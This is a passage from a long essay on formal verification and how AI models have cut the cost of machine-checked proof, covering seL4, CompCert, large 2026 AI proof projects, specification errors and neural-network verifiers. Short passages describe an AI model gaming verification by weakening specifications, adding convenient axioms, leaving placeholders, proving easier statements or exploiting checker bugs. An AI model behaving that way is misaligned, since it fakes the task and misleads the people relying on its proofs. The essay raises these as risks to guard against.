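Dividing proofs differently can prevent some breaks. One seL4 project aims to prove that programs cannot learn secrets from the timing of other programs. For years, its work kept breaking the kernel's existing proofs, but in 2026 Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney reported that a new approach to one part of it had removed the main cause. Other developers are separating proofs that apply to every processor from those that apply to only one, which should reduce maintenance. They have also automated much of the work of extending the proofs to new circuit boards, and such support now exists for all of seL4's Arm platforms. This may remove most of the wait for an expert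 when developers make this routine kind of change.

This approach has limits inside the kernel because the kernel's functions depend so heavily on one another. Heiser sees more promise in the components around the kernel. In the operating system his group is building on seL4, most of these have fewer than 500 lines. The kernel isolates the components from one another, so people can verify each one separately, and changing one should leave the other proofs intact if its interface stays the same. That condition is hard to meet. Members of the seL4 project, quoted by Donaldson, found that interfaces between parts of a proof were "rarely small or stable".

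Automatic repair would help with the breaks that remain. PROVERS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to reduce the work of repairing proofs, and Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at such repairs. The task should suit them, since the old proof supplies much of the argument, and the checker shows where it fails and rejects wrong fixes. Donaldson also suggests that an AI agent could watch for unstable proofs and adjust the annotations or solver settings until they pass again. But for now this is an expert's judgement, since he gives no success rates or time savings.

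Proof repair also works only if the specification is still right. When a change alters what the system should do, someone has to rewrite the specification first. An AI model that could edit both the proof and the specification might weaken the specification to make the proof pass, and the checker would not detect this.

### How far the 1979 prediction held

De Millo and colleagues were plainly wrong about local edits and self-contained additions. They were also wrong about the two large changes to seL4, where re-verification took between a sixth and a third of the earlier effort. Their prediction is most accurate when a change removes an assumption that the whole proof depends on, as running on several cores does. Instability is a separate problem, since it can require new proof work even after an edit that doesn't change the program's behaviour.

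Their argument is stronger over a system's lifetime than for any single change. Six changes like reply capabilities would take about as much work as the proof that preceded them. By Heiser's figures, seL4's proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million since the team first proved the kernel correct, while its code has grown only from 8,500 lines to between 10,000 and 12,000. Much of the added proof covers new processors and security properties, so it isn't all maintenance.

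## How far has AI cut the cost of proof?

People did most of the work on the seL4 and CompCert proofs, and their labour was most of the cost. In 2025 AI models began to take over some of this work. By late 2026 they were writing proofs 40 to 1,000 times as long as seL4's in days or weeks.

### Why proof suits language models

A language model can write a convincing argument with a false step in it. In most kinds of work a person has to find the mistake, but in formal proof a checker finds it automatically. Suppose a model tries to prove Hoare's division program correct using the invariant x = r + q, which omits y. The equation is true before the first round, when r is x and q is 0. But each round lowers r by y and raises q by only 1, so the total changes unless y is 1. The checker rejects that step, and the model can use the rejection to work out the right invariant, x = r + y × q.

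A model that usually fails to prove a theorem can still be useful, because a proof checker will identify any valid proof it produces. If one attempt in five succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one valid proof. In practice the chance is lower, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Ten attempts at writing a program are harder to use than ten attempts at a proof, because tests can't show which program is correct for every input.

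In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream, partly because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a model invents, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann also expected AI to increase the demand for proof, because people would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than review that code themselves. Weak demand had held verification back for decades, so higher demand could matter as much as lower cost.

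Checking a proof requires knowing what the model was supposed to prove. A model could add a convenient axiom, leave a placeholder where a proof should be, or prove an easier statement. Careful teams therefore check which axioms the finished proof uses and compare its statement with one that people have approved.

### From single steps to whole projects

Early results were poor. GPT-4 proved only 20% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4's proofs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did somewhat better on a verified file system, completing 38% of the proofs.

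In 2025 Galois, a formal methods company, tried Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on proofs in a proof assistant. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent could complete many complex steps alone, which surprised the expert who ran the trial, but that it still needed the expert as a "project manager".

In July 2025, Category Labs, which develops a blockchain, spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that any transaction its network accepts can pay at least its processing fee. The proof was about a model of the design, and the company says that AI agents were much less effective then.

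Benchmark results in 2026 depended heavily on how researchers used the model. One model used Lean to verify 46.2% of a small set of programs when it simply tried to repair its failed proofs. It reached 69.2% when the software around it split each goal into smaller ones, passed on the checker's error messages and revised the proofs. On a larger set, a similar method solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Preliminary results on a whole code repository, a cryptographic library written in Rust, were still weak.

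Other teams were already applying AI to production code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process in which tools translate Rust code into Lean, existing libraries of cryptographic definitions supply the statements to prove, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, look for the proofs.

Ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, at every compression level, for files of up to about a gigabyte. The model behind the agents had no special training in proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on a later attempt to break the program. In 105 million runs, the tester found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

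Galois had become much more confident by the time it published *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, which argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification. In November 2026, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made formal verification mainstream, as Kleppmann had forecast eleven months earlier. Keles's evidence was a rapid increase in the number of start-ups and the interest of prominent developers. This shows growing demand, but not what share of software has been verified.

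### 123 libraries that should not crash

The largest project so far began with existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz fuzzes open-source libraries with small test programs. Each takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library, for example as a file to read.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to turn fuzz tests, which check for crashes on the inputs tried, into proofs that the test program doesn't crash on any input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs from 123 libraries exit normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

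The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines of proof per instruction, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines. Keles puts it at a billion, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to 143 million, which is much closer to Smith's figure.

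Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug made the XML library libexpat write past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs. Attempting a proof tends to expose such bugs, because a program that can crash can't be proved crash-free. In some cases Claude had to repair a library before completing the proof, so the theorem applies to the repaired version.

These results are much weaker than functional correctness. A program that misread every file would pass if it always exited normally. The theorems also cover only single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V machine running Linux, and only the parts of each library that the test program uses. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the compressed format, which is a stronger result.

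The project could cover 123 libraries in large part because of the property it chose. The fuzz tests supplied a specification for each library, so nobody had to write them separately. Theorem had used the same idea in *lf-lean*, an earlier project that translated Rocq into Lean. There, people write a generator once, and it produces a specification for every task of the same kind. If the generator takes 20 working days to write, the human work per task is two days for ten tasks, but less than ten minutes for a thousand.

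The company Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification in the translation project. The requirement in translation is always that the result means the same as the original. A team writing new software has to decide what each part should do, and the generator doesn't help with that.

Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors rather than RISC-V, usually with glibc, a larger standard library than the one in Anthropic's proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes how much harder this makes the work. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, the glibc version on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions. One routine it calls, which compares two strings of text, has 14 instructions on RISC-V, but the version glibc uses on the team's x86 processor has 316, including 45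 jumps.

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started their project in mid-September 2026, with frontier models and expert guidance. About six weeks later, they had a model of x86 in Lean and a proof about complete runs of a program. The proof shows that every run that gets past glibc's start-up ends as specified, but it allows the program to crash or get stuck before then. It also assumes one particular processor and no outside interference. The team had to build most of its framework in those six weeks, so later proofs should take less time.

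### Signal's encryption in machine code

Google DeepMind chose a harder property and a smaller target. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The proofs are about libsignal's machine code for 64-bit Arm processors.

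The work had four parts:

1. An AI agent wrote specifications in Lean under human guidance.
2. A formal model defined what each Arm instruction does.
3. A team of AI agents searched for proofs without human help.
4. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, accepted a proof only if it established the approved specification.

The proofs cover the handshake in which two phones agree on a secret key, including its protection against future quantum computers. They also cover the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. They show that outsiders can't learn the key from the handshake and that the parties are who they claim to be. They also show that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again after a break-in. These results depend on assumptions about the underlying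 cryptography and what an attacker can do.

DeepMind's team proved these properties for a small program that calls Signal's unmodified code. The program handles one-to-one sessions and messages, and the result doesn't cover all of libsignal (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

The project reportedly took five people four weeks, or at most about 0.4 person-years. This presumably excludes the years of work on the AI models. The agents' proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is about five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, so checking those lines is a substantial job.

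*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the same result on the same day but gave a count of over three million lines. The reason for the difference is unclear. The shorter count may cover only part of the work or leave out tool-generated text.

### The parallel in mathematics

Mathematics has a longer record of the delay between a proof and its machine-checked version. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Georges Gonthier completed a version in Rocq 29 years later, in 2005, in about 60,000 lines. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and no complete machine-checked version existed until August 2026, 31 years later. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in Lean, and the Lean community certified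 it the next day.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project in 2024 to formalise the proof, and expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude completed a formal proof in 11 days. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and otherwise commented on priorities or gave encouragement. Claude's agents built on Mathlib and on some of the Imperial College project's work.

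The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which statements depend on which others. An agent could pick a statement from the map and prove it while other agents worked on other statements. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones this way.

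Claude underestimated how fast this would go. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks to finish the argument for one major ingredient, a theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

Agents wrote the 29,511 theorems used in the final proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. It had the advantage of following a known argument, whereas most programs have no written argument for their correctness. But the individual steps of a software proof tend to be much shallower. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis complained that program verifications were too long and dull for anyone to read, but that doesn't stop agents from writing them.

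AI can also produce new mathematics faster than anyone formalises it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post by Buzzard's Xena Project. That left roughly 400 for people to check in the usual way. The amounts of machine-checked and unchecked mathematics were both far larger than a year before. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

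### What a proof costs now

The table compares the 2026 projects with seL4, but their times are not in the same units. Eleven days of work by dozens of agents is not equivalent to 11 person-days, and running the agents costs money.

| Project | What the proof shows | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | A kernel does only what its full specification allows | 165,000 | 11 person-years |
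| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | A theorem with a known informal proof | 13 million | 11 days |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries, October 2026 | 239 test programs do not crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million | Weeks |
| Zellic and V12, October 2026 | Once past start-up, an x86 program ends as specified | – | About 6 weeks |
| Signal, November 2026 | Security properties of one-to-one messaging | About 6.5 million | 5 people for 4 weeks |

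The best figure for computing costs comes from the Fermat's Last Theorem project. Claude produced about six billion output tokens (the word fragments in which models write), or about 200,000 per theorem. At an assumed price of $25 per million, these would cost $150,000, enough to pay one engineer for about seven months at the seL4 team's rate of roughly $250,000 per person-year. The real cost was higher because this estimate excludes the large amount of text the agents had to read.

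On these assumptions, a line of the Fermat proof cost about one cent, while a line of seL4's proof cost about $17. This more than thousandfold difference overstates how much cheaper proof has become, because AI models write far more lines than they need. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a version that appeared five days later and proves the same result in 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

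People wrote seL4's proofs at about 15,000 lines per person-year. At that pace, the library proofs would have taken 12,000 person-years, but this isn't an estimate of the labour saved, because nobody would have written them that way.

Human time is a better measure. If the reported 0.4 person-years is right, the Signal proofs took about a twenty-eighth of the human work that seL4's did. But the two projects proved different things, and Signal's cryptographic code doesn't have to manage a whole computer's memory as seL4 does. The comparison safely shows only that a small team can now prove a deep result about real code in a month, far faster than any recorded project from the seL4 era did.

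Large companies with access to their own best models did most of this work, so the price for others could be quite different. One smaller experiment suggests it need not be high for them. Over three days, Anthropic's researchers had agents on three personal Claude subscriptions formalise Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

The published results also include little information about failures. A count of 123 verified libraries doesn't give a success rate without the number that Claude attempted. Each project can also be split into many statements or programs that agents work on separately, which makes it well suited to modular proof. An interconnected kernel running on several processor cores would be a much harder test, and the library proofs don't even cover multithreaded programs.

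### Has proof become cheaper faster than code?

AI lowers the ratio of proof effort to programming effort only if it reduces the first proportionally more than the second. It had already made code easy to produce by the time it could write long proofs. Kleppmann's forecast and Theorem's project both start from the worry that models produce more code than people can review.

The ratio also depends on work that AI doesn't speed up. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it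 doesn't yet settle whether the code is correct.

Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, the proofs took 11, and the specification work took about half a person-year. As a rough illustration, suppose AI speeds up the proofs and the programming by the amounts below but leaves the specification time unchanged.

| Proof faster by a factor of | Programming faster by a factor of | Assurance work divided by building work |
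|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.3 |

If proof and kernel development both become ten times faster, the ratio rises, because the specification still takes as long as before. Proof would have to become about 17 times faster to keep the ratio at 5.2, and beyond a factor of 100, faster proof barely lowers it. These speed-ups are hypothetical, and AI can help with specifications too, as it did for Signal. Building a kernel also involves design decisions that AI may not speed up tenfold.

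Between mid-2025 and late 2026, the cost of proof probably fell faster than the cost of code. At the start of that period, models could already write useful programs but needed an expert to manage them when they wrote proofs. By the end, they were completing proofs that experts had expected to take years. The case is strongest where the specification already exists, as with a famous theorem or a fuzz test.

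Nobody appears to have measured both speed-ups on the same project. To do so, a team would have to build and verify a new system with AI, and record the human hours and computing costs separately for the specification, the code and the proof. A smaller test could repeat Jain and colleagues' study of F* users with AI agents, since that study already provides a human baseline for a few textbook exercises.

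## What does a proof leave unchecked?

AI has made proofs easier to write, but every proof still depends on its trusted base, and a program with a valid proof can still fail if there is a mistake in that base. If someone built a calculator around Hoare's division program, the proof would not rule out mistakes in at least five places.

| Layer | What the proof takes for granted | A mistake the proof would miss |
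|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user wants a quotient and a remainder | The user wanted 17 ÷ 5 to give 3.4 |
| Model of the machine | Numbers can be as large as they need to be | The processor keeps only 8 bits, so it stores 300 as 44 |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | "At least y" becomes "more than y", so 15 ÷ 5 gives 2, remainder 5 |
| Surrounding code | The program receives the numbers the user typed | The keypad code swaps x and y |
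| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof with a missing case |

### A valid proof of a weak specification

IronFleet is a verified system that keeps copies of a service on several computers, so that the service survives if some of them fail. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a request to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5 could take it to 7 instead of 6. IronFleet's code prevents this by recognising repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) disabled this feature by changing seven lines of the program, and the program still passed verification.

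The proof was valid for both versions, so a user who knew only that IronFleet was verified could not tell whether it would count correctly. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the service itself could filter out repeats. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug, because programmers generally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once.

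### Bugs in verified systems

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers on random programs. Their tool, Csmith, generates programs that should each have only one possible result. If one compiler's version gives a different result from the others, that compiler almost certainly has a bug. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

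CompCert had bugs too, but they were all outside the proofs. Six were in the unverified front end, which processes the C program before the proved passes begin. One of these made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code bugs in the proved optimisation passes and found none, while all the other compilers had such bugs in their optimisation passes. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end.

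Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in the text that users sent, so a user could hide a second command inside the first.

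Three bugs were in the verification tools. The tool that ran IronFleet's proofs missed the message that the prover had crashed, because it stopped reading the prover's output too early. It then reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with the wrong libraries.

The AI-written version of zlib shows the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two bugs in it. One was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If a malicious file makes n equal to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserves only 23 bytes and can then write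 far more.

| Layer | CompCert | Three distributed systems | zlib in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model of the machine | 2 | – | 0 |
| Surrounding code | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Tools and runtime | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Violations of a proved property | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CompCert column leaves out a few crashes in the compiler itself. One of the 11 shim-layer bugs appeared in code generated from a proved program, which ran out of a kind of memory that the proof didn't model.

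For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. They found 12 bugs in the protocols that keep the computers in agreement, with at least one in each system, whereas the verified systems had none. The total bug counts are not comparable, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But these protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

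The bugs also occurred in a small part of the trusted base. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically had only a few hundred lines, and the team built tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A verified system therefore still needs testing, but testers can concentrate on much less code.

Proof protects a component by adding redundancy. A proven component can violate a property that someone meant to prove only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one. If each kind of mistake independently affected one function in ten, at most one in a hundred would have matching mistakes. This protection is weaker if one AI model writes both the code and the specification, because the same misinterpretation of the task may appear in both.

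### When the model of the world is wrong

CompCert's two PowerPC bugs involved an instruction that sets aside memory. The instruction has 16 bits for the amount, enough for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert generated one with −44,432. The proof's model of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the error. The next tool in the chain rejected the number, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would for any out-of-range number.

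Chapar had no such safeguard. Its algorithm was designed and proved correct for a reliable network, but its servers sent their updates by UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. If the network repeated an old update, a server applied it again and could overwrite a newer one. A user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself, which the system was supposed to prevent.

Processor models also commonly leave out how long each instruction takes. A proof based on such a model cannot rule out that someone could learn a program's secrets by measuring its running time, which is why the seL4 developers have a separate project on timing.

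Errors in the proof checker could do the most damage, because one checker serves many proofs. Donaldson and his colleagues found bugs in commercial tools that companies use to approve hardware designs, including some that made a tool "prove" false statements. Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice. A person is unlikely to write a false proof that accidentally exploits one, but an AI agent that tries thousands of proofs until one passes is more likely to. Keles reports that people now consider this possibility whenever a new Lean proof appears.

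### Has the bottleneck moved to specifications?

A proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so Donaldson thinks reviewing and testing specifications is more important than ever. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. When a proof took years, other researchers reviewed it and built on it, and an expert who had proved something trivial would have lost their reputation. Experts can't give that much attention to a thousand times as many proofs. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list the properties they have proved.

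Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving it correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations can't be interrupted, and whether the computer can run out of memory. The proof may also concern a model of the code instead of the code itself. Category Labs, which proved a property of its blockchain's design, says such a proof can miss bugs where the implementation differs from the model.

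Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move to specifications, but argued that writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, as it was for seL4. But when AI writes the proof, even a quick specification can take most of the human time.

Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries avoid much of this difficulty. "Never crashes" needs little specification beyond the existing fuzz tests, and because the proofs are about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles adds that one model of a processor can serve programs in every language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model for each language. But Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

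Many serious bugs don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave, such as a website that shows one customer another's orders. Automated tools rarely detect these logic bugs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. This approach may need no written specification, but it can't show that no logic bugs are left.

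### How well does AI write specifications?

A model can make a false statement provable without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The model translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. All the specially trained translation models in the test sometimes did this, and the ones best at translating correct statements did it most.

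The other studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite also found many errors:

| Task | Result on the easier test | Result on the test of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stating graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% compiled | 60.5% meant the same as the original |
| Describing real systems in TLA+ | Nearly 100% on syntax | About 46% on agreement with the code |

In one case, researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's specification passed every check, but it essentially reproduced the one in the paper that introduced the protocol and had little to do with etcd's code. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications for Verus.

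Another experiment with etcd went better. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant and caught a real, unfixed* (2026) describes a tool that derives a specification from what the code does. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool found a failure that matched an etcd bug a user had reported in April 2026. The model's training data ended before then, so it could not have included the report.

These results are compatible because finding a bug is less demanding than proving that there are none. If a bad specification produces a false alarm, a programmer can run the code and dismiss the alarm, but if it leads to a successful proof, nothing reveals the mistake. So AI-written specifications are already useful for finding bugs, but their error rates are too high for anyone to rely on them in a proof without review.

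Human experts also make mistakes in specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that the specification of a verified cryptographic library from Cryspen contained a wrong rounding constant. The two companies were in a public dispute, which gave Symbolic Software a motive to look for faults, but others can check the constant against the published standard. On the same day, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reported that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely.

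### Can people review all these specifications?

Reading a specification instead of the code saves less time than one might expect. Among the seven verified systems compared earlier by lines of proof, the specification ranged from about a fifth of the code's length to slightly more than its full length, with a median of half. If AI writes ten times as much code and specifications stay half as long as the code, people will have five times as many lines of specification to read as they once had lines of code.

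Reviewers can also test a specification by running it. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, describes a specification for CHERI, a design that adds memory protection to processors. Engineers could test this specification by ordinary methods, running it and comparing its results with those of actual designs. Tolmach and Klaus suggest checking AI-written models of code in a similar way, by running the model and the original program on the same random inputs.

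Another method is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier again. In three parts of IronFleet, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the handling of repeated requests without breaking the proof. They also proved from the specification alone that a single request could take the counter to any value, which showed that the specification was incomplete.

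AI agents could run such tests in large numbers, but a person still has to decide whether the program needs the behaviour that the specification leaves out. The IronFleet researchers and developers disagreed about this even after seeing the same evidence.

Sharing specifications would reduce the work further. Many people use and scrutinise a model of a processor or the definitions in Mathlib, much as De Millo and colleagues said mathematicians do with theorems. A specification for a single company's billing software gets no such scrutiny, and most AI-written code is probably more like the billing software. People may be able to review a few important properties of such code but not a full specification.

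### Software with no precise specification

Some software has no complete specification that anyone could review. Keles compares a database to a car engine, because both have a simple interface and a precise job. A user interface is more like a car seat, which depends on guidelines, taste and what users ask for, and no formula defines a correct one. Keles thinks that the closer software is to its users, the harder it is to say what would make it correct.

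In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) argues that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't settle it. For example, a bank can prove that its app never sends the same payment twice, but it has to ask customers whether they understand the confirmation screen.

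## What does this history predict for the assurance of AI?

Engineers can state exactly what the program that runs an AI chatbot's model should do, but nobody can write down everything the model itself should and shouldn't say. The history of formal verification therefore supports different predictions for the program and the model.

### The software around the model

Inference software receives users' messages, runs the model and returns its answers. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland recently started Keystone, a project that uses AI to build inference software with machine-checked proofs. Donaldson likes this target because its specification is unusually clean for such a large system. A transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, computes the next token as a mathematical function of the preceding text and the model's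 parameters, the numbers set during training.

The code is far more complicated than the function, because providers need it to be fast. For example, if two people send the same long document with different questions, the server can process the document once and reuse the result. A bug in this shortcut could make the server reuse a result for the wrong person, so that part of one customer's conversation affects another's answer. Keystone's proofs would have to show that the fast program still computes the same function as the simple one. The seL4 proofs did this for an operating system kernel.

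Rounding complicates even this specification. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and the tiny difference that results can occasionally change the next word a model produces. The specification must fix the order of additions or set a limit on acceptable error. Inference software also does many things at the same time, and this kind of concurrency has kept the multicore version of seL4 unproved for more than eight years.

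ARIA, the British government research agency that funds Keystone, has the cybersecurity teams in its *Safeguarded AI* programme work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each verified system. The attacks are a sensible addition, since nearly all known bugs in verified systems were in parts that had been assumed correct rather than proved.

Proofs like Keystone's would protect users from crashes and leaks, but not from harmful model outputs. If the model produces dangerous advice, correct software will deliver it unchanged.

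### How to prove something about a neural network

Some researchers try to prove facts about the network's own behaviour. They choose a set of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, then try to show that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For instance, the inputs might be all images that differ from a certain photo of a stop sign by at most 2 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the unacceptable outputs might be all labels other than "stop sign".

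A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this works. The input, x, can be any number from −1 to 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two results, so its output is the size of x without its sign, and can never exceed 1. A verifier can try to prove this limit in several ways:

1. It can calculate a range for each neuron. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active together.
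2. It can put a straight line above each neuron's output. The lines (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2 work for all x from −1 to 1. When the verifier adds them, x cancels out and the limit is exactly 1.
3. It can split the problem into cases. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The same holds the other way round if x is positive.

Larger networks usually need both the lines and the cases. Verifiers work through the network layer by layer, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how they enclose all possible outputs of each layer in a simple shape. The shape also includes some outputs that the network can't produce, and this extra space tends to grow with each layer. Splitting the problem into cases can reduce the extra space, but a network with 300 neurons of this kind could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases.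 The general problem is NP-hard, so tools for large networks often allow "unknown" as a result.

### From 13,000 parameters to 138 million

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier based on an SMT solver. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

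The same problems now appear in a yearly competition that allows 116 seconds for each one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. To reach its overall score, the winner must have solved at least one of the 18 problems about this network. But the score doesn't show whether the solution was a proof or a counterexample, and the easiest of these problems allow only a single pixel to change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same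 largest network, which has been used as a test since 2022.

AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The table compares it with networks from the competition.

| Networks in the competition | Parameters | Kimi K2 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, also Reluplex's test in 2017 | 13,000 | 77 million |
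| Small transformers that classify images | Up to 76,000 | 13 million |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | Up to 3.8 million | 260,000 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 7,200 |

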